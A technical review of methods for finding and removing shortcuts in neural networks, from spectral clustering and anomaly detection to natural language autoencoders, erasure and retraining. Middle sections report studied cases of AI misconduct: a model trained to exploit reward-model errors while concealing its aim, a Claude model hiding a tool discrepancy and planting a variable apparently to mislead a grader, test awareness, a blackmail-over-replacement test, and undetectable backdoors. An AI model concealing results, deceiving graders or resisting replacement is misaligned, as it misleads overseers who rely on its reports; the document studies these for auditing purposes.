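Even sound interventions may not identify a single explanation of what a network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For the function A OR B, for example, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both give the right output. When the researchers instead started from an algorithm and looked for the activations that carry it out, they found that more than one algorithm fitted the same network.

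Reproducing the output is thus a weak test of an explanation, and it may be weaker still in language models. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the most likely tokens in the output distribution. A circuit that gets the top answer right may therefore leave out much of what the full model computes.

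Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable when the aim is to change a behaviour, but less reassuring when the aim is to rule out a shortcut, because a circuit without the shortcut can fit just as well as one that includes it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) took this point further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which examines causal abstraction, the standard formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Causal abstraction requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps,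 and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score on the name-completion task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, so the match came from the maps.

Going back to linear maps prevents this result but misses anything a network stores in a nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to permit. A practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the map scores as well there, the score on the trained network should not count as evidence.

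All of these objections apply to a claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. They matter less for the bypass test, which claims only that the output changes when the cue changes and the mediator does not. If the mediator is a form or another readable result, and the network's design fixes its location, the test needs no map and rival circuits don't affect the measurement. If the mediator is a direction that somebody had to search for in the activations, the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the direction is the right one.

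## Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

Patching and the bypass test both require a researcher to suspect a particular shortcut first, because she has to choose which cue to change and which mediator to hold fixed. She cannot test every possibility. If an input has 1,000 properties that might matter, testing each one takes 1,000 experiments, testing every pair takes 499,500, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million. An attribution graph doesn't require a suspected cue, but it does require a prompt on which the shortcut operates, and nobody may have tried such a prompt.

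Depending on the search method, a candidate shortcut may appear as a group of images, a single flagged input or a sentence about what an activation contains. An intervention is then needed to confirm it.

### Grouping inputs by how the classifier decided

Lapuschkin and colleagues built the best-known early method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied to image classifiers and game-playing networks. It sorts images by the evidence the classifier used, whatever the images look like to a person. For each image, a procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the classifier's score $f(x)$ and divides it among the pixels, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

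$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The shares form a heatmap. SpRAy compares all the heatmaps for one class in pairs, links the similar ones and looks for clusters. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third linked to the fourth. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair, and $D$ the diagonal matrix that counts each heatmap's links. The eigenvalues of $D - A$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. Groups in real data overlap a little, so a researcher looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a large gap.

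SpRAy found that an older type of classifier, which is not a neural network, used four strategies to recognize horses in photographs. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a source tag in the corner of the picture (one for portrait format and one for landscape). About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

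The more persuasive example came from a neural network trained on the same dataset. Its software padded photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and noticed it only when the clusters for "aeroplane" separated sharply. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering in two dimensions, so that a person can see unusual groups.

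These finds do not give a detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in those classifiers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small datasets in which the accidental cue almost always agreed with the label. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so a classifier that judges an object by its colour can produce nearly the same map as one that judges it by its shape. When the groups are very unequal, the exceptions may be too few to form a cluster. Even so, Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

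### From heatmaps to activations

In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) cluster images by their activations in a trained image transformer. They average the last layer's activations over all the patches of each image, compress the result to 50 numbers and divide the images into two clusters. From the 20 most typical images in each cluster, they select the 200 patches that differ most from the patches in the other cluster. One language model describes these patches, and another names a possible shortcut from the descriptions.

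A person or an automatic rule can then decide which cluster contains the shortcut. The rule favours a cluster whose images come mostly from one class, and on which the classifier is confidently right about images from that class and confidently wrong about the rest. To find the shortcut in a new image, the method compares each patch of the image with the patches it has already collected.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Images with the shortcut that the method flagged | Images without it that the method flagged |
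|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumours | Coloured bandages | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | Letters marking left or right | 100% | 0% |
| Cartons and storage chests | Chinese watermarks | 86.0% | 8.5% |

All three shortcuts were common and known beforehand. Half of the benign tumours in the training data had bandages, for example, but only 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones did. The method searches on the validation set, which was a tenth of the size and had a similar mix. That set would have contained about one malignant tumour with a bandage, which left almost no examples for the part of the automatic rule that looks for confident mistakes.

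In a user study, 50 people read the language models' descriptions without seeing any images and picked the shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. The descriptions were informative, but the researchers had already chosen the right cluster and checked that the correct answer was among the options. When the language models received patches from the other cluster, they also named shortcuts, such as "the presence of skin" in pictures of skin tumours. The researchers had prompted the models for a shortcut, so a fluent answer was not evidence that one existed.

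On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the method found collars, neckties and jewellery instead of gender, which Kuhn and colleagues had expected. The dataset's labels confirmed many of these correlations. Two clusters are a poor summary of a classifier with a dozen shortcuts, and removing one shortcut can make the classifier rely more on another.

### Flagging one unusual computation

Clustering works best on a shortcut that affects many inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for the rare ones. It compares the network's activations on a new input with those on a reference set of inputs that the developers trust, and raises a flag when they differ too much. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

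$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the new activation, $\mu$ is the average over the reference set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.

Suppose the diagnostic system has one activation for "fluid on the X-ray" and another for the diagnosis that normally follows from it. On trusted X-rays, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An X-ray that gives (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while one that gives (−2, 2), the diagnosis without the fluid, has a distance of about 8.9. In both cases each activation is two standard deviations from its average, and only the combination is unusual. A developer might set the threshold at the distance that 1% of trusted inputs exceed, which keeps the false alarm rate at 1% as long as new inputs resemble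 the trusted ones.

In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the context. An anomaly detector separated untruthful cases from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen untruthful case looked more anomalous than a randomly chosen truthful one 95% of the time. However, these models followed a sharp rule tied to one word, and an accidental shortcut may blend into ordinary processing much more gradually.

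The method depends heavily on the reference set. If the pneumonia detector used the hospital's identity on every trusted X-ray, the distance stays small when it does so again. The method may also flag an X-ray from a new type of scanner even if the network reads it correctly. A layer with 4,000 activations needs more than 4,000 trusted inputs for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse.

A related idea is to flag a whole network as having learned a shortcut. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, define the distance between two neurons as $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of their activations over many inputs. They connect neurons at increasing distances and record the lifetime of each loop of connected neurons, meaning the range of distances over which it persists. They trained 70 image classifiers on clean data and 70 on each of six datasets altered so that networks would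 learn a shortcut. The average loop lifetime differed significantly between the clean group and each of the six altered groups. But this result compares groups of networks, and a developer with a single network would not have 70 clean ones to compare it with. The test also doesn't identify the inputs on which the network uses the shortcut.

### Descriptions in words

After a method finds a cluster or a large distance, somebody still has to work out what is unusual. A sparse autoencoder gives part of the answer, but its features have no names at first. A person or a model has to look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and name what they share, and a label that works on those inputs may fail when the data change (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

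Natural language autoencoders produce a description directly. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the procedure. It uses two further copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error

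$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

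The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty during the main training to keep the text readable. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

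Explanations that allowed better reconstruction were usually more informative, but not always. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the explanations could reveal knowledge the model had not stated, show that a hint had misled it, or expose that it had made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued.

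The explanations' main weakness is that they contain false statements. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which more training did not reduce. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These findings concern claims about the input text, which can be checked by reading it. Finding a shortcut depends on claims about the model's internal state, which cannot be checked against any text.

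Intervening on a model's activations can provide some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although text explanations of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, so the explanation had identified something that affected the answer, at least in this setting. The behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

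### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test whether these tools find unsuspected flaws by planting one and keeping it secret from the people searching. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, which score answers during training. The model was first trained on invented research papers that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of them while concealing the reason. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not.

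Documents in the training data described the flaw, which made the task much easier. In practice, a flaw may come from a few obscure examples, or from no identifiable examples at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with an AI agent as auditor and without access to the training data. The flawed model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of reward-model errors, not just list them.

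Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's explanations across the response, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

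That is a real improvement on a hard task, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The comparison also favoured the new tool in some ways. The autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model, so its parameters already contained the invented research. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the older rules gave such reports too little. The tool's explanations also depended on which layer it read. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw can't know in advance which layer to read. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder gave no benefit.

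### How internal evidence changed a developer's assessment

Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The most useful cases are those where the output alone supported a different interpretation.

During the audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked for a simple sum and told the model to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The explanations indicated that the model had computed 491 before the tool ran and then relied on that earlier result. They contained words related to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone, although its behavior looks like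 deliberate concealment. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model computed 491 early and relied on it. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was processing the question, and it contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. The graph does not show whether the model planned to deceive.

The system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes a contrasting case. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable to the script declaring that it had not. A reader of the script might take the variable for a leftover from an earlier draft. The explanations, however, described it as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one. If the explanations are right, the case is considerably more serious.

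The same tool's findings affect how much a developer should trust good test results. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, that reason for behaving well will be absent in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the tool's explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports a share of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. The share rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. It is useful for comparing evaluations, but nobody has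 shown that 26% is the true rate, or that recognising a test changed what the model did in the counted transcripts.

The tool also helped researchers fix a problem in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, and in one case before the only plausible clue, the word "vodka". This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the researchers found such examples when they searched for them.

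Because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. Monitoring a whole training run this way would take too much compute, but probes and sparse autoencoders might need little enough to make it feasible.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the shortcut is rare. Suppose a shortcut is active in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, and a detector catches 99% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million inputs, the result is:

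| | Shortcut active | Shortcut not active |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 flags, 99 (about 1%) are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct flag. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

The rates measured for Kuhn and colleagues' bandage detector show that flags are less reliable when the feature is rare. About a quarter of the training images had bandages, and with that mix about 86% of the detector's flags would be correct. If only 1 image in 10,000 had a bandage, the same rates would make fewer than 0.2% of the flags correct. Reading more tokens also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, a transcript with 50 explanations would have a 4.9% chance of at least one such mention.

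A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. In that case, a detector with the same error rates would reduce the 10,098 flags above to about 98 correct ones and 100 false ones. Two detectors that read the same activations are unlikely to have fully independent errors, and a causal test of each remaining candidate is better evidence. An off-the-shelf filter is not necessarily a neutral second opinion either. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) found that several widely used safety classifiers rely partly on a shortcut of their own, which the paper links to an imbalance in training labels.

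### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing can put an upper limit on how common a shortcut is. If a detector catches a share $s$ of the active cases, and careful checking of its flags confirms none among $n$ randomly chosen inputs, then with 95% confidence the shortcut is active in less than about

$$\frac{3}{ns}$$

of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a detection rate of 99%, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. A shortcut active in 1 of 10,000 inputs would escape such a search 37% of the time simply because no detected case came up. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the sample, so it says little about a shortcut that depends on circumstances found only after release.

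The value of $s$ is harder to estimate. Researchers can measure it only on shortcuts they have planted or already know about, and have to assume that unknown ones are equally easy to detect. Results from the blackmail test, in which a model learns compromising facts about an engineer who plans to replace it, give reason to doubt this assumption. The natural language autoencoder found fewer signs of test awareness than the model's own written text contained. Samples of fifty random tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even explanations from tokens right beside it did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model contains information that no verbalizer can express, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour.

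An audit that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor who would detect such an objective 15% of the time finds nothing. If the auditor never reports a hidden objective that isn't there, the chance falls only to $0.85/1.85$, or about 46%. Ten independent audits that found nothing would lower it to about 16%, but repeated runs of the same agent with the same tools tend to miss the same things.

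Better tools cannot guarantee that testers will find deliberately planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. Under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, they proved that behaviour planted in certain simple networks can stay hidden even from a tester who can read every parameter. These proofs concern an adversary who designs the behaviour to stay hidden, and accidental shortcuts have no such designer. The source tags and blue borders that SpRAy found, for example, were easy to see once somebody knew where to look.

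## Removing a known shortcut, or keeping training from using it

Once someone notices the source tag on the horse pictures, the easiest fix is to crop it out and retrain. But many cues can't be cropped out. A drain appears on a chest X-ray because doctors have already treated a collapsed lung, and a biography carries traces of its subject's gender in almost every sentence. Sometimes the original training data are gone, or a new training run costs too much. In these cases, a developer has to edit the trained network, or train with the cue present and stop the network from relying on it.

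### Erasing a direction

The simplest edit assumes that the network stores the property along one direction. Let $h$ be an activation and $v$ a vector of length 1 in that direction. Erasure subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the product $v\cdot h$ is 2, so erasure subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. Nothing remains along $v$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Two activations that differed only along $v$ become identical, so any later layer gives the same output for both.

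How much this achieves depends on $v$. Suppose activations average $(1, 1)$ for scans from hospital A and $(-1, -1)$ for scans from hospital B. A probe that reads only the first number can separate the hospitals. Erasing the direction it reads, $(1, 0)$, leaves averages of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so a new probe can use the second number. Erasing the direction between the two averages, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, moves both to $(0, 0)$. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that when the averages are equal, and only then, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, than one that ignores the activation. Their method, also called LEACE, equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the activations.

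A nonlinear reader can still recover the property. Let hospital A's scans produce $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ equally often, and hospital B's $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so linear erasure finds nothing to remove. Yet the product of the two numbers is always 1 for A and −1 for B. One ordinary layer can compute $|a+b| - |a-b|$, which is 2 for A and −2 for B, and every later layer can then read the hospital linearly. (A straight line can also classify three of the four points correctly, so the guarantee limits a linear reader's loss but not its accuracy.)

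Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this while training an image transformer on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching backgrounds. They used LEACE to erase information about the background at block 9. A newly fitted linear probe for the background then had an AUROC of only 0.59 at that block, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two more layers.

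Erasure also damages any feature whose direction overlaps with $v$, and superposition makes such overlaps likely. If the direction for "pneumonia" lies at 60 degrees to the direction for the hospital, erasing the hospital direction shortens the pneumonia direction to 87% of its length.

### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

A developer needs examples labelled for the property to find the direction between two averages. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method, SHIFT, for cases where no labelled examples separate the shortcut from the task. They trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using activations that Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, computed from short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier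 should use profession or gender.

1. Rewrite the language model's activations as sparse-autoencoder features.
2. Estimate each feature's effect on the classifier's output and keep those with a substantial effect. This left 67 features.
3. Read the passages on which each feature is active, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, many of which responded to gendered words.
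4. Set those features to zero. If desired, retrain the classifier on the original data while they stay at zero.

The test biographies contained equal numbers of men and women in both professions.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Agreement with gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
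| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. Removing the features fixed most of this, and retraining closed nearly all of the remaining gap to a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining helped for the same reason it would help the two-weight classifier, whose intended weight had stopped growing too early. Deleting whole neurons worked less well, reaching 75.5% even when the researchers chose the neurons using balanced data.

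SHIFT is a strong result because the researchers did not need any biographies of male nurses to remove the shortcut. But the shortcut was easy for people to recognise, and the model was small enough for a person to inspect every relevant feature.

Later tests have been less encouraging about sparse autoencoders as a general tool for removal. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark, which scores a removal by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

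$$\frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with balanced training} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

On the figures above, SHIFT without retraining would score $26.6/31.1$, or about 86%. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with better scores on the usual measures, such as how accurately they rebuild activations, were not reliably better on practical tasks like this one. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Setting features to zero was ineffective, so they had to set them to negative values. Removing several topics at once had side effects at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

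### Pruning neurons and suppressing paths

Ordinary pruning deletes the neurons that matter least, to make a network smaller. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, delete some of those that matter most. They reason that a neuron which pushes hard towards the model's preferred answer may be applying a habit from other data that is unhelpful on the present task. For each neuron they follow the score $M$ of the preferred answer as the neuron's weight $w$ grows from zero to its actual value:

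$$w\int_0^1 M'(\alpha w)\,d\alpha = M(w) - M(0)$$

The right-hand side is how much the score would fall if only that neuron were removed. Ali and colleagues average this over ten examples, try deleting the top 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer at a time, and keep the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy. For yes/no questions on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was highest when they deleted 35% of the neurons in the chosen layer, or about 5,000 of 14,336.

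Choosing the layer requires examples with correct answers, although scoring the neurons does not. With 32 layers and eight percentages, there are 256 candidate settings, but accuracy on ten examples can take only 11 values. The chosen setting could therefore easily have failed on new questions, but it worked well. On a sentiment task, the setting that removed all errors on the ten examples also cut Llama 2's test error from 11.1% to 6.5%, while deleting random neurons had almost no effect.

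It is less clear whether the deleted neurons carried a shortcut. The ten examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, and pruning might raise accuracy by correcting a general preference for answering "yes". To settle this, the researchers would need a task with a known cue that they could reverse.

A deepfake detector trained on faces from one family of forging tools can learn the traces those tools leave, and then miss forgeries made in other ways. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit a linear probe that predicts which tool made each fake, and take the few directions that account for most of the probe's weights. They then give every neuron in one layer a tool score, for its alignment with these directions, and a real/fake score, for its alignment with the boundary between real and fake. They treat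 neurons with a tool score near the top and a real/fake score above the median as shortcut neurons, and scale them down or set them to zero whenever the detector runs.

The largest gain came from Xception, a convolutional network trained on reenacted faces (where one person's expressions drive another's face) and tested on edited ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.38, which is below chance, to 0.91. Before the change, it had tended to rate real faces as more suspicious than fake ones. ResNet, another convolutional network, also started below chance on the same test, at 0.40, but the method raised it only to 0.41. Across three other architectures, no gain on an unseen category reached 0.03. The method can clearly work, but the Xception result is not a good estimate of its usual effect.

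Deleting neurons in one layer can also fail because the information has already spread or because backup components take over. In *TraceRouter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore suppress a route across several layers. They target harmful content, such as instructions for making a pesticide.

1. Compare prompts with and without the harmful content, and find the earliest layer where attention from the harmful words to the nouns they describe peaks.
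2. Use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active on the harmful prompts, and trace them back to the layer's neurons.
3. Set those source neurons to zero and measure how much each later neuron changes. Multiply the change by how often and how strongly the neuron is normally active.
4. In each later layer, multiply the activations of the highest-scoring neurons by $1-\lambda$ and leave the others alone.

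Shi and colleagues got their best results on the image generator Stable Diffusion with $\lambda = 2$, which multiplies the activations by −1 and so reverses their effect. They describe the method as severing the harmful path, but that description fits $\lambda = 1$, which sets the activations to zero. Farrell and colleagues also found that setting activations to zero was not enough.

Suppressing the whole path blocked more harmful output than suppressing the source neurons alone, in image generators, language models and models that handle both text and images. Suppressing random neurons of matching strength made Stable Diffusion less safe than before, so the choice of neurons matters.

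| Method | What it removes | Best-known gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning | The most influential neurons in one layer | Yes/no questions on Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy from 75.2% to 82.4% | Not measured on other tasks |
| Neuron editing | Neurons that affect the decision and also identify the forging tool | Unseen edited faces on Xception: AUROC from 0.38 to 0.91 | At most 0.001 on familiar forgeries |
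| TraceRouter | Neurons along a route for harmful content | Attacks blocked on Llama 3 8B: from 63.2% to 99.6% | 0.8 points on general knowledge |

The gains are not comparable, because only the deepfake test measures accuracy after a known cue has changed. TraceRouter's figure is an average over five types of jailbreak. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge does not measure whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

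### Changing how much each example counts

Edits act on a network that has already learned the shortcut. The oldest remedies in training give more weight to examples that contradict it. In the two-weight classifier with 10% exceptions, the first step was proportional to $(1, 2.4)$, so the accidental feature grew faster. If each exception counts nine times as much as an ordinary example, the two groups have equal total weight and the first step is proportional to

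$$0.5\,(1, 3) + 0.5\,(1, -3) = (1, 0).$$

The accidental weight stays at zero. Both groups then have the same scores, so every later step leaves it there too.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights adapt during training. They minimise the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid \text{group } g]$$

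On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with this objective. Adding a strong penalty on large weights raised it to 84.6%. Without such a penalty, a big network can memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves hardly anything to reweight.

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a repair that takes less computation. They trained the network normally, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer on a small set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on each background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network had therefore already represented the birds well, and only its last layer had given the background too much weight.

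The networks in the Waterbirds experiment had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they could recognise birds before they saw the biased data. The experiment therefore doesn't necessarily contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that a shortcut can keep the intended feature from developing. Last-layer retraining should help much less when a network has to learn the intended feature from the biased data alone.

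### Penalising reliance on a direction

If no training example contradicts the shortcut, reweighting has nothing to work with. A developer can instead add a term to the loss that measures how much the output depends on the cue. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this for parts of the input in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using masks that marked the parts a model should ignore. Fel and colleagues apply the idea to a direction $v$ inside the network. With $s(h)$ as the output score, the simplest version is

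$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)^2\big].$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. In the two-weight classifier, with $v$ along the accidental feature, the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$, which keeps the accidental weight small while the intended weight grows. The network can still represent the cue without penalty, as long as the score does not depend on it.

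The experiment used a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, in which every background matched its bird. The background direction was the average difference in activation when 64 other birds were each shown on both backgrounds, computed without using the species. Accuracy in the worst group was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with various forms of the penalty on the last layer.

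The method used to estimate $v$ affects the result more than how well $v$ detects the cue would suggest. On a frozen network, using the average difference gave about 90% accuracy in the worst group, while using the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same images gave about 80%. Fitting a probe may tilt its direction to cancel unrelated variation. This improves detection, but the direction no longer matches the change that a new background causes.

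Some versions of the penalty multiply the rate of change by $v\cdot h$, the amount of the cue in the activation. A network can lower that product by no longer representing the background, and in these experiments it did. This would be harmful if another task needed the background.

#### Describing the shortcut in words

Fel and colleagues used a language model to choose which features to penalise in a test on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Every training image with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an X-ray model's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated diseased from healthy images. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each feature using two prompts, one for whether it marked a tube or line, and the other only for whether it marked something that was not evidence of the disease. With the second prompt, it also flagged electrode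 leads, printed text and image borders.

The researchers used the high-scoring features to sort images into pairs, computed directions from the differences, and trained a new classifier with the penalty. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With eight directions instead of one, the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases, even though the researchers had computed the directions without using drain labels.

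That makes a verbal description a plausible substitute for labels. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error is around ten points. The evidence that the method exceeds balanced training is therefore weak. An accuracy of about 56% in the worst group would also be far too low for clinical use.

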